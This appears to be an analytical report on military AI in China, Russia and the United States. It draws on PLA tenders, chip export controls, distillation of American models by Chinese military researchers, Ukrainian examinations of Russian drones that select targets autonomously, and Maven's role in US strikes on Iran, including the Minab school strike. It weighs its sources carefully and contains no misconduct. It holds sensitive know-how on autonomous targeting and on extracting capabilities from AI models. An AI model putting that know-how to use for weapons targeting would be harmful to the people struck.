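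Most of the projects had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system. They took this pattern as a sign of experiments and prototypes. That seems right, since a few months is long enough to build a demonstration but rarely to equip a whole force. The PLA may be trying many ideas cheaply and planning to drop most of them.

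### The search for American chips

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware in PLA procurement documents from between 2023 and 2026. They were testing an argument by Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that argument because it wants to sell to China.

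In May 2025, one PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules barred from sale to China. It wanted them for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of language models. In July 2025, another buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20 chips for simulation. A year earlier, a unit had sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Renting computing time would let the unit use American chips without importing them.

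These notices are good evidence that the PLA is interested in American chips, but poor evidence of how much it depends on them. Sixteen H100s would fill two standard servers, enough for a laboratory to run and adapt mid-sized models but far too few to train a leading one. The notices do not show whether the chips arrived, and many other PLA documents require domestic technology. Reuters reviewed tenders and patents in October 2025 and found that PLA affiliates were seeking and using chips from the Chinese company Huawei (Taipei Times, 2025).

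McFaul and Bresnick also argue that chip controls would slow the PLA indirectly, because it uses models that commercial laboratories trained on American hardware. The argument is strongest for tasks that need the newest models and weaker for translation or document searches, since the PLA can keep using models it has already downloaded. McFaul and Bresnick favour stronger restrictions, and CSET published their analysis two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills to tighten the controls.

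### Tenders that name Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee, published an investigation of Chinese AI models. Their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) draws partly on PLA tenders, but it mainly examines why American companies use these models. The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, and received classified briefings.

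*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS carried by Prokerala, describes tenders that show the PLA choosing among several commercial developers. In October 2024 the PLA sought GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request for comments issued in May required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax models to work on an internal network with no internet access, for use in writing software and building AI agents. Another notice was for help with medical records and clinical decisions, so a PLA tender that names a model may have little to do with fighting.

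The example that sounds most aggressive is a notice dated 10 July for a cyber range, a closed network on which staff practise attacks and defences. It specified DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used the model. McFaul and Bresnick quote the same phrases from a cyber range notice that they date to March 2025 and attribute to a unit in Anhui Province. The unit may have issued the notice twice, two units may have used the same wording, or one date may be wrong, so combining the two lists could count one cyber range twice.

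A tender naming DeepSeek is not evidence that the company helped the PLA. DeepSeek, Qwen and the others have open-weight versions, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States and told the committees that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. A PLA unit could do the same without the developer's knowledge.

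In Zhipu's case, the committees alleged direct contact. They reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau's work, they said, includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for high confidence. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists a classified annex to the report, so the public cannot examine all the supporting material.

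The committees' Republican chairmen openly want to extend federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek and keep Chinese models out of government contract work. The House Select Committee on China has also published a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, seeking tighter rules on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. These policy goals are a reason to treat the committees' interpretation of the tenders with caution, but they do not make the tenders false. The CSET researchers found similar requests for DeepSeek and Qwen in their own collection.

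### What research papers and patents add

Papers can show how researchers built something, which tenders rarely do. In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Much of the material came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that studies China largely as a security problem. Sunny Cheung, a fellow there, had analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links.

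The review concerned distillation, in which developers train a model, usually a smaller one, on another model's outputs. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, and their own model could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for software that monitors social media. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

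Other papers were about running AI on small machines. A team at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video after losing its communications link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

The evidence of borrowing from American models is convincing where a paper names GPT-3.5 or Claude. Not every paper on distillation is evidence of borrowing, because engineers also use the technique to compress their own models. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also well behind the best American models by 2026. A distilled model usually remains weaker than its source, as Trevor Koverko of the data company Sapien says in ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train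 their defence systems* (2026).

Papers and patents are also biased evidence. Researchers gain from publishing successes, and a patent can protect an idea that nobody builds. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the commercial security firm Recorded Future, draws partly on patents to conclude that the PLA has "very likely" used foreign and Chinese models in intelligence tools. The cautious wording is appropriate because a patent describes a method without showing that anyone uses it.

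### How far the method can be trusted

Public notices leave out secret purchases, so they understate the total. They are also likely to overstate the share of newcomers and small experimental projects, because established state firms probably get much of the most sensitive work. McFaul and colleagues say that their data cannot represent all of the PLA's AI purchases.

Award notices are stronger evidence than requests because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. Neither shows that the product worked or that a unit kept using it, so outsiders need other evidence for that. For example, they can tell that the TB-001 drone is in service because the Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. They are much less likely to see software running on a computer in a command post.

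The apparent size of China's military AI programme can depend on how researchers search procurement records. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020. A search for two Chinese words meaning roughly "smart" and "intelligent" found 1,617 tenders over more than five years, while CSET's broader method found more than 9,000 requests in two years. Neither number measures the amount of military AI. For example, a search for "smart" will pick up security systems for buildings and miss a tender for a neural network if its title doesn't use the word. Datenna sells procurement data to customers that include defence agencies, so it gains from interest in the subject.

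Human readers can also find the wording ambiguous. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects. Some of the space notices were so short that Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations. They kept the doubtful cases, so their results may somewhat overstate the PLA's interest in AI for space.

The researchers' work is also becoming harder to check. The requests behind the February 2026 study are no longer accessible online. Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual documents because they are sensitive, but they invite readers with questions to contact them. In October 2025, Reuters could not verify every tender in an earlier Jamestown collection on DeepSeek, according to the Taipei Times.

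Foreign attention has probably helped reduce access to notices, though old ones can also disappear for ordinary reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that Beijing had restricted overseas access to Chinese databases partly in response to American think tank reports, including CSET's. If units respond to publicity by posting fewer notices, a later drop could reflect greater secrecy rather than less buying. The PLA is less likely to post false tenders on a large scale, because thousands of them would also waste its own suppliers' time.

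### What China says in reply

China's government has not publicly answered the tender studies in detail. Its foreign ministry and the PLA did not respond to Reuters about the July 2026 review, and the defence ministry had not responded about the Jamestown tenders in October 2025. Silence is normal for these bodies and does not confirm the findings.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not dispute any particular PLA purchase in two replies to related American claims. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. Mao said she had not read the reports but that the United States should stop making "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). She attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.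 When Washington ordered its agencies to stop using DeepSeek the next month, she objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", in the words of People's Daily Online's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026).

### Russia's closed purchasing records

Russian procurement records were once a similar source. Russia's procurement laws require state bodies and many state companies to post tenders and contracts on a central website, which analysts used to follow military construction, repairs and suppliers. Secret defence orders never appeared there, and the government began limiting access to records of other military purchases before 2022.

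After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia hid much more of its state purchasing. A decree of March 2022 let state companies under foreign sanctions keep their purchases and suppliers' names off the government procurement website. State bodies can also use closed tenders, which only invited suppliers see. The stated reason is protection from sanctions, but the rules also hide the companies a researcher would need to identify to trace military AI. The website also blocks many visitors from abroad.

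Universities, hospitals, regional governments and some military units still post ordinary purchases publicly, and regional notices can include drones or equipment for soldiers. Patents, journal articles and court rulings in disputes between suppliers provide other clues. In 2025 the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the German magazine Der Spiegel reported on more than two million Russian military procurement documents, which Danwatch had collected from the public database by getting around its access limits. The files included detailed plans of nuclear missile bases. Builders need such plans to bid, but the defence ministry can order targeting software from a single approved company without posting anything.

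## What combat use shows, chiefly about Russia

Russia can keep its purchase orders secret, but Ukrainian specialists take apart the drones that fall in Ukraine and publish what they find. This probably makes Russian drones the best-documented military AI in any of the three programmes. American AI leaves little to recover on a battlefield, because the software that helps plan strikes runs on distant servers. Outsiders know about its use against Iran from officials, leaks and accounts of an unpublished inquiry.

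### What Ukraine finds in the wreckage

Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database, War & Sanctions, of foreign parts from Russian weapons. In January 2026 it contained more than 5,350 electronic components. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, picked out the drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total.

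Those shares are better evidence about ordinary electronics than about AI. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI software, and Swiss companies made more than a fifth of them. The Swiss share probably reflects STMicroelectronics, whose small control chips are common in drones but mostly too weak to recognise objects in live video.

Nvidia's Jetson modules are much better evidence. A Jetson is a computer small enough for a robot or drone but fast enough to run a vision network on board. According to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, the database had 6,377 component records in November 2026, nine of them for Nvidia parts. The parts came from several kinds of weapon, including Lancet and V2U attack drones, the Shahed-136 and a cruise missile. These nine records do not show how many weapons of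 each kind carry a module.

Finding a Jetson in a weapon also doesn't show what it is used for. It could be recognising targets or navigating by comparing the ground below with stored images. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module in the S-71 Monochrome "may indicate" the use of AI.

China matters to Russian drone production despite its low share of the parts. Bondar sorted parts by the location of the maker's headquarters, and also describes China and Hong Kong as the main route by which restricted chips reach Russia. The V2U has Chinese motors and batteries, and its Nvidia module sits on a board from the Chinese company Leetop. RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, found Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors throughout the small-drone industry, including in Ukraine's supply chain.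 Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it does not sell Jetson modules in Russia and would cut off any distributor that broke American export rules. But it sells them to students and start-ups elsewhere, so resale is hard to prevent.

### Who chooses the target

In terminal guidance, an operator marks a target on the video feed, and software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it for the last stretch of the flight. The drone can do this even if jamming cuts the radio link. In target selection by machine, the software searches the video for kinds of object it has been trained to recognise and chooses which one to attack by a programmed rule, without an operator marking a target. Both functions can run on the same computer, so a list of a drone's parts rarely shows which one it has.

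The evidence for terminal guidance is strong. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood, has it as standard. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and roughly 400 Lancets in September 2025. Price helps explain the difference, since the first Molniyas cost around $300 each and a Lancet costs about $50,000.

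The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, implies that its drone does more. It has credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, and a Lancet operator told an interviewer that an AI aid called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. Bondar links the name to IRRA, the company's civilian software for tasks such as monitoring energy sites. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike on a sea drone told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a person were steering. Even if "Ira" does steer the final approach, it takes over only after someone has chosen the target.

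Russia's V2U drone is the strongest evidence of target selection by machine. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said it could "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted that June and July had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have helped select targets. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have approved a target after launch. These later drones reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that finds and labels objects in images.

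Someone could still have chosen the target beforehand. A crew can load coordinates or a picture of a particular building, or limit the search to a strip of road, and a missing modem is consistent with any of these. Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. That wording seems right for the late-2025 drones, given the recognition software and reports from the front of drones picking their own targets.

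The evidence for Bondar's most striking example is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Ukraine had not yet found a V2U without a modem, so an operator may have redirected them. Witnesses on the ground also couldn't have known what route the drones were meant to fly. Bondar suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says this is an inference from images.

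A later case from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, adds evidence from software. In August 2026 ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, an article in Ukrainian, reported that a Russian drone had killed three people at a petrol station and that its onboard computer, not a person, had decided to strike. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators recovered a Jetson Orin with unencrypted object-recognition code. Readable code is much better evidence than a chip, because a specialist can check which objects the program is written to detect. But it can't show what instructions the crew gave before launch unless those were also stored on the drone.

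Together, the finds suggest that terminal guidance is routine in Russian drones and that a small number of them select targets by machine. Almost all the evidence for machine target selection comes through Ukraine. TechRadar, a technology website, noted in July 2026 that other sources had not independently confirmed Ukraine's description of the V2U as an AI-enabled weapon.

### Gaps in the Ukrainian evidence

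Ukraine stands to gain from its findings about Russian weapons. Reports of American chips in them help it argue for tighter export controls, and reports of a drone that hunts people by itself attract attention abroad. But Ukraine publishes photographs and names the parts, so manufacturers can dispute the findings. Ukrainian specialists also gave the less dramatic explanation of the Lancet strike, while the more impressive one would have benefited the Russian company.

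The wreckage is a biased sample of what Russia flies, because a drone that hits its target usually destroys its own electronics. Examiners learn most from drones that jam, crash or fail to explode. Any software they recover is only the version on board that day. Russian developers can retrain a network and send the new version to units, which load it before the next launch. One company, Kronshtadt, markets a system, Mushtra-E, that lets air force and field units retrain recognition software on footage from their own drones.

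Russia may also be holding systems back. Bondar thinks this unlikely for the coordinated swarms that Kronshtadt has promoted since 2021, because Russia readily tests unfinished weapons in Ukraine and Ukrainian soldiers interviewed by CSIS had not seen these swarms in use. That argument works well for cheap front-line drones, but it is much weaker for anything Russia would want to save for a war with NATO, and it doesn't apply to software used only in headquarters.

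### Who builds and flies the drones

Russia's most successful AI drones came from its less ambitious companies. Kronshtadt works mainly on government contracts and has advertised AI-assisted control stations and a large combat drone that would command a swarm. Ukraine has repeatedly shot down Kronshtadt's Orion drone and found no advanced onboard computing in the wreckage. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. ZALA, which has ties to the arms maker Kalashnikov, has done better by developing software for civilian customers and reusing it in weapons.

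The Molniya drone started in volunteer workshops, where engineers could test ideas quickly with soldiers. Once it had proved useful, the state paid to expand production, and a company called Sudoplatov took over supervising the work. Project Archangel, a volunteer project that the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, opened drone schools in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. In August 2025 it agreed to help Kalashnikov select independent designs for mass production.

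The defence ministry built its own version of this system in August 2024, when Belousov set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies. Rubicon develops drones, trains crews and fights, and its units get equipment directly from manufacturers. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) lists a computer vision group and an AI group among the 13 groups in Rubicon's innovation department. Rubicon grew from 1,450 people to about 5,000 in the year to spring 2026. Only about 270 of them worked in its seven departments, which cover research, analysis and other functions, so its AI staff must be a small part of the organisation.

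Rubicon's reputation comes mostly from money, good crews and choice of targets. It attacks supply routes, hunts Ukrainian drone teams and intercepts the heavy night bombers that Russian troops call Baba Yaga. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at CNA, an American research organisation, told The Kyiv Independent that these bombers had "long been a sore point for the Russians". A fall in Ukrainian bomber flights would be evidence that Rubicon is effective, but it would not be evidence that Rubicon's AI is effective.

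Russia is now trying to spread these methods through the Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch it formally created in 2025. The branch had about 87,000 people at the end of that year and plans to reach 165,000 by the end of 2026. Russia has been missing its monthly recruitment targets, and Rubicon has lowered its standards to grow. About 600 of Rubicon's people followed their former commander to the 50th Unmanned Systems Brigade, and there have been several attempts to cut or remove Rubicon's research centre.

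Outsiders can see less of the AI in Russian command posts. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026), Bondar finds that Russia no longer prioritizes a single automated command system for all its forces. Bondar also finds that Russian developers mostly adapt foreign open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, rather than training large models from scratch.

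### AI in the air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The first phase of the American part, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days, but US forces were bombing Iran again by July. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said publicly that the military had used the Maven Smart System to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets over those 38 days. This is the firmest official statement about AI in the war, and it establishes that Maven was used in the strikes throughout the campaign.

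"Used Maven" could mean that software found the target, or only that staff entered one they already had, so it doesn't mean that AI chose 13,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that once vision software has marked a target and an analyst has confirmed it, Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

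The Pentagon's usage figures have the same problem. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next, and unclassified use rose 38%. Daily use of language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that the models read and write. The Pentagon put the increase in peak use at 4,425%, which implies an earlier peak of roughly 440 million tokens a day.

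CSIS infers from earlier growth that Maven has around 80,000 users. If so, 20 billion tokens in a day is about 250,000 per user, as much as a heavy user might use when writing code. Most of that text probably came from automated agents and long documents rather than from people typing questions. The Pentagon gave no specific examples of what the models produced.

The claim about targets in the first 24 hours has also changed as people repeated it. CSIS says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, "suggested" roughly 1,000. No official has confirmed The Decoder's version. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, said in March that AI could reduce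 work that takes hours or days to seconds. He did not name any systems, DefenseScoop reported.

An average of one strike every 86 seconds, or a thousand in a day, doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because planners can prepare a list for months before a war and attack much of it on the first day. To judge how much people decided, outsiders would need to know who reviewed each target, for how long, and how often they rejected the software's recommendations. The Pentagon has released none of this. CSIS suggests that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its analysis relies partly on documents from Palantir, which sells the system, and gives no error rates.

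Official figures also measure activity rather than success. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces.

### The Minab school strike

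On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while American senators, in a July letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), cited reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. By 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, officials told The New York Times (2026). The school had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base, and Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated intelligence.

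The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting explains how that could happen. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The military also has an optional extra check on the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it.

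Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blamed people. In September Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources also described overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, reduces that list to AI alone in its headline.

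These accounts can mostly be reconciled. If people failed to correct the database and Maven drew on it, the software could have recommended striking a school that the database listed as a naval facility. A person could then have approved the strike, as the retired general David Petraeus believes happened. In that case, the AI would have passed on a human error quickly and with an appearance of authority. This seems the most likely explanation, but outsiders can't confirm it without Maven's logs or the full inquiry.

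The Pentagon has not made either available. Independent investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the command then needed to look further into failures going back years. In May Cooper told Congress that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (the IRGC is Iran's Revolutionary Guards). Even if that is correct, it doesn't explain why missiles hit the school building. In July the senators asked for the complete, unredacted investigation. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections.

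Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may well help, since software that compared old target records with a public map could have flagged the school for someone to check.

### China has no comparable record

The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. No foreign laboratory has a collection of PLA drones shot down in combat, and no campaign has produced strike totals or an inquiry into a mistaken attack. The Chinese parts in Russian drones are mostly commercial products, so they are evidence of what Chinese industry sells, not of what the PLA has in service.

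Russia has had every reason to use a working drone swarm during four years of heavy fighting, so the absence of one in combat is a fairly good sign that it doesn't have one ready. The same inference doesn't work for China, which has had no such reason. A PLA swarm would have left no trace on a battlefield whether it worked or existed only in a tender.

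## Where the computing is housed and what outsiders can observe

Rivals cannot learn about AI software used in a headquarters by examining wreckage, but large-scale AI computing needs buildings, power equipment and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Outsiders can use these images to find many of the world's biggest data centres and estimate how many chips they hold. They can rarely tell whether a site is used for military work, because armed forces often use the same companies and buildings as civilian customers, and the computers needed for much military work would fit in one room.

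### Kinds of site

Military AI runs in five main kinds of place, which differ in who owns the building and who operates the machines.

| Kind of site | Who owns and runs it | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned data centre | The state owns it; its staff or contractors run it | Planned AI Arsenal centres |
| Contractor-run site | A company owns it and runs it for the military | Part of the Sovereign AI Infrastructure request |
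| Classified cloud region | A cloud company runs it on a closed network | Amazon's secret and top secret regions |
| Commercial centre on military land | The state keeps the land; a company builds and runs the centre | Planned centre at Fort Bliss, Texas |
| Computers carried with the forces | The military | Container-sized units in the field, chips inside drones |

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one unit. Amazon opened a region for American intelligence agencies' top secret data in 2014 and one for secret data in 2017, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle now sell similar services. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity for the US government across its unclassified, secret and top secret regions. That is more than 40 times the power drawn by El Capitan, the government's largest supercomputer for nuclear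 weapons work. If Amazon builds it all, its government cloud could easily have more computing power than the machines the government owns.

### The United States

The Pentagon wants more computing hardware of its own. Its budget documents for the AI Arsenal, quoted by DefenseScoop, describe "hardened" data centres that would be built at the same time at several unnamed sites. All would be accredited as SCIFs, so staff could use the most closely held intelligence in the same building as the chips. An official said the new infrastructure would also support AI in the rest of the federal government. The money depends on the stalled reconciliation bill.

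Hardening data centres, or protecting them against attack, has become a practical concern. In the first days of the war with Iran, drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities. DefenseScoop described this as probably the first publicly confirmed combat strike on a giant American-run data centre.

The Army has chosen a cheaper approach, leasing land to developers. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) says the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data centre operator CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for the centres, run them and eventually dismantle them. The Army expected the first computing at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027 and at Dugway in fiscal 2029. Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its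 Bases* (2026) gives the lease term as 50 years.

It is unclear how much of this computing the Army would use. In its announcement, the Army calls the centres "commercial" but also promises more computing for "the warfighter", without giving a figure for the military's share. The deals were not final in March. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, an In These Times article sympathetic to local opponents, reported in December that Carlyle now had the lease at Fort Bliss.

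In November the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, on 25-year leases that it could extend. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army prefers a power plant and a data centre together, will consider a power plant alone, and will reject a data centre without a power plant. Proposals are due by 18 January 2027. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* describes a similar plan for underused land on Air Force bases.

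Data centres on leased federal land may be easier for the government to inspect than ordinary commercial ones. The government may keep inspection rights on federal land through construction and operation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). But neighbours and journalists usually can't enter a base.

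The energy department has its own computing sites because it, rather than the Pentagon, is responsible for designing and maintaining American nuclear warheads. Its El Capitan supercomputer is at Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. In 2025 its Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico installed an OpenAI model on the Venado supercomputer and moved the machine to a classified network. That year the department also chose four sites where private companies could build AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a history of nuclear work, but the new centres would not necessarily do any.

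The office chatbots on GenAI.mil handle only unclassified data and run on separate machines from the models on classified networks, even when the same company supplies both. The portal's user count of 1.7 million therefore does not indicate how many chips the classified networks have or how heavily those chips are used.

### China

The PLA's National University of Defence Technology, in Changsha, built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. The machine went to a national centre in Guangzhou that civilian scientists also use. In 2015 Washington restricted exports to the university and the centre over suspected nuclear weapons research, and the university later replaced Tianhe-2's American accelerator chips with its own. Chinese institutions have since mostly stopped submitting their best machines to the TOP500, the international ranking of supercomputers, so outsiders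 know much less about the later ones. Supercomputers like Tianhe-2 are also a poor guide to AI capacity, because they are built for high-precision scientific calculations rather than the lower-precision arithmetic that suits AI.

Most computing in China is civilian. Under a state programme called East Data, West Computing, companies and local governments build data centres in inland regions where land and power are cheap. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counts 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large or very large data centres in 2023. The programme's target was a national capacity of 300 exaflops in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second).

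The research firm Trivium China (2026) put Inner Mongolia's AI computing capacity at 277 exaflops in May 2026, about 17% of the national total. That implies more than 1,600 exaflops nationwide. This total can't be compared directly with China's target, which is about a fifth as large, because the target used 32-bit arithmetic. Counts of AI computing normally use less precise formats, in which the same chip can do far more calculations. In Inner Mongolia, projects already in operation accounted for only 7.46% of the planned investment.

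Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, has estimated the computing at two of the region's sites, but its pages on them don't identify a military user. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site near Hohhot has computing equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) gives 123,000 for a site run by the data centre company VNET, where the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

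The PLA probably does much of its sensitive AI work on its own servers, since it issues tenders for Chinese models that run on networks with no internet connection. It has also tried to rent time on outside supercomputers. Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent could host less sensitive projects, but they don't publish lists of military customers.

### Russia

Russia's defence ministry has a data centre at its National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, which opened in 2014. State media have put its computing speed at 16 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), but no outsider has confirmed this. The ministry has not published a usable figure for the computing at Era, its research campus, so outsiders can learn more from Era about where some of the researchers work than about the computing power they have.

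The known AI machines belong mainly to Sber, a majority state-owned bank, and Yandex, a search and cloud company. Yandex entered three supercomputers in the TOP500 in 2021, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so the three machines together were equal to roughly 1,200 H100s, or 1.5% of the current estimate for Horinger. Sber's two machines were smaller.

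These figures are five years old and give only a minimum. Trade data from 2024 show that an Indian drug company shipped about 1,100 Dell servers to Russia. Each server can hold eight advanced Nvidia or AMD chips. If all of them were full, that one route carried almost 9,000 chips, several times Yandex's 2021 capacity. The records don't show whether the defence ministry received any.

Russia's limited computing power matters less for its drones than for its other AI. A handful of chips is enough to train a network that recognises vehicles. Training a large language model from scratch takes many thousands, which is probably one reason Russian developers of command software adapt foreign models.

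### How export controls limit chips

American export rules restrict the advanced AI chips that China and Russia can buy and, since November 2026, those they can rent abroad. The Pentagon is limited instead by money, electricity, construction time and the output of chip factories, most of them in Taiwan.

The United States first barred sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, widened the ban a year later, and partly relaxed it in January 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), exporters can apply to sell certain chips to China if they ship no more than half as many there as to American customers. Military buyers remain excluded, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The rule also requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. Exporters must list any remote users who are based in China, Russia or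 certain other places, or whose parent company is based there.

In May the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need a licence to receive advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips owned by data centres in other countries and use them over the internet.

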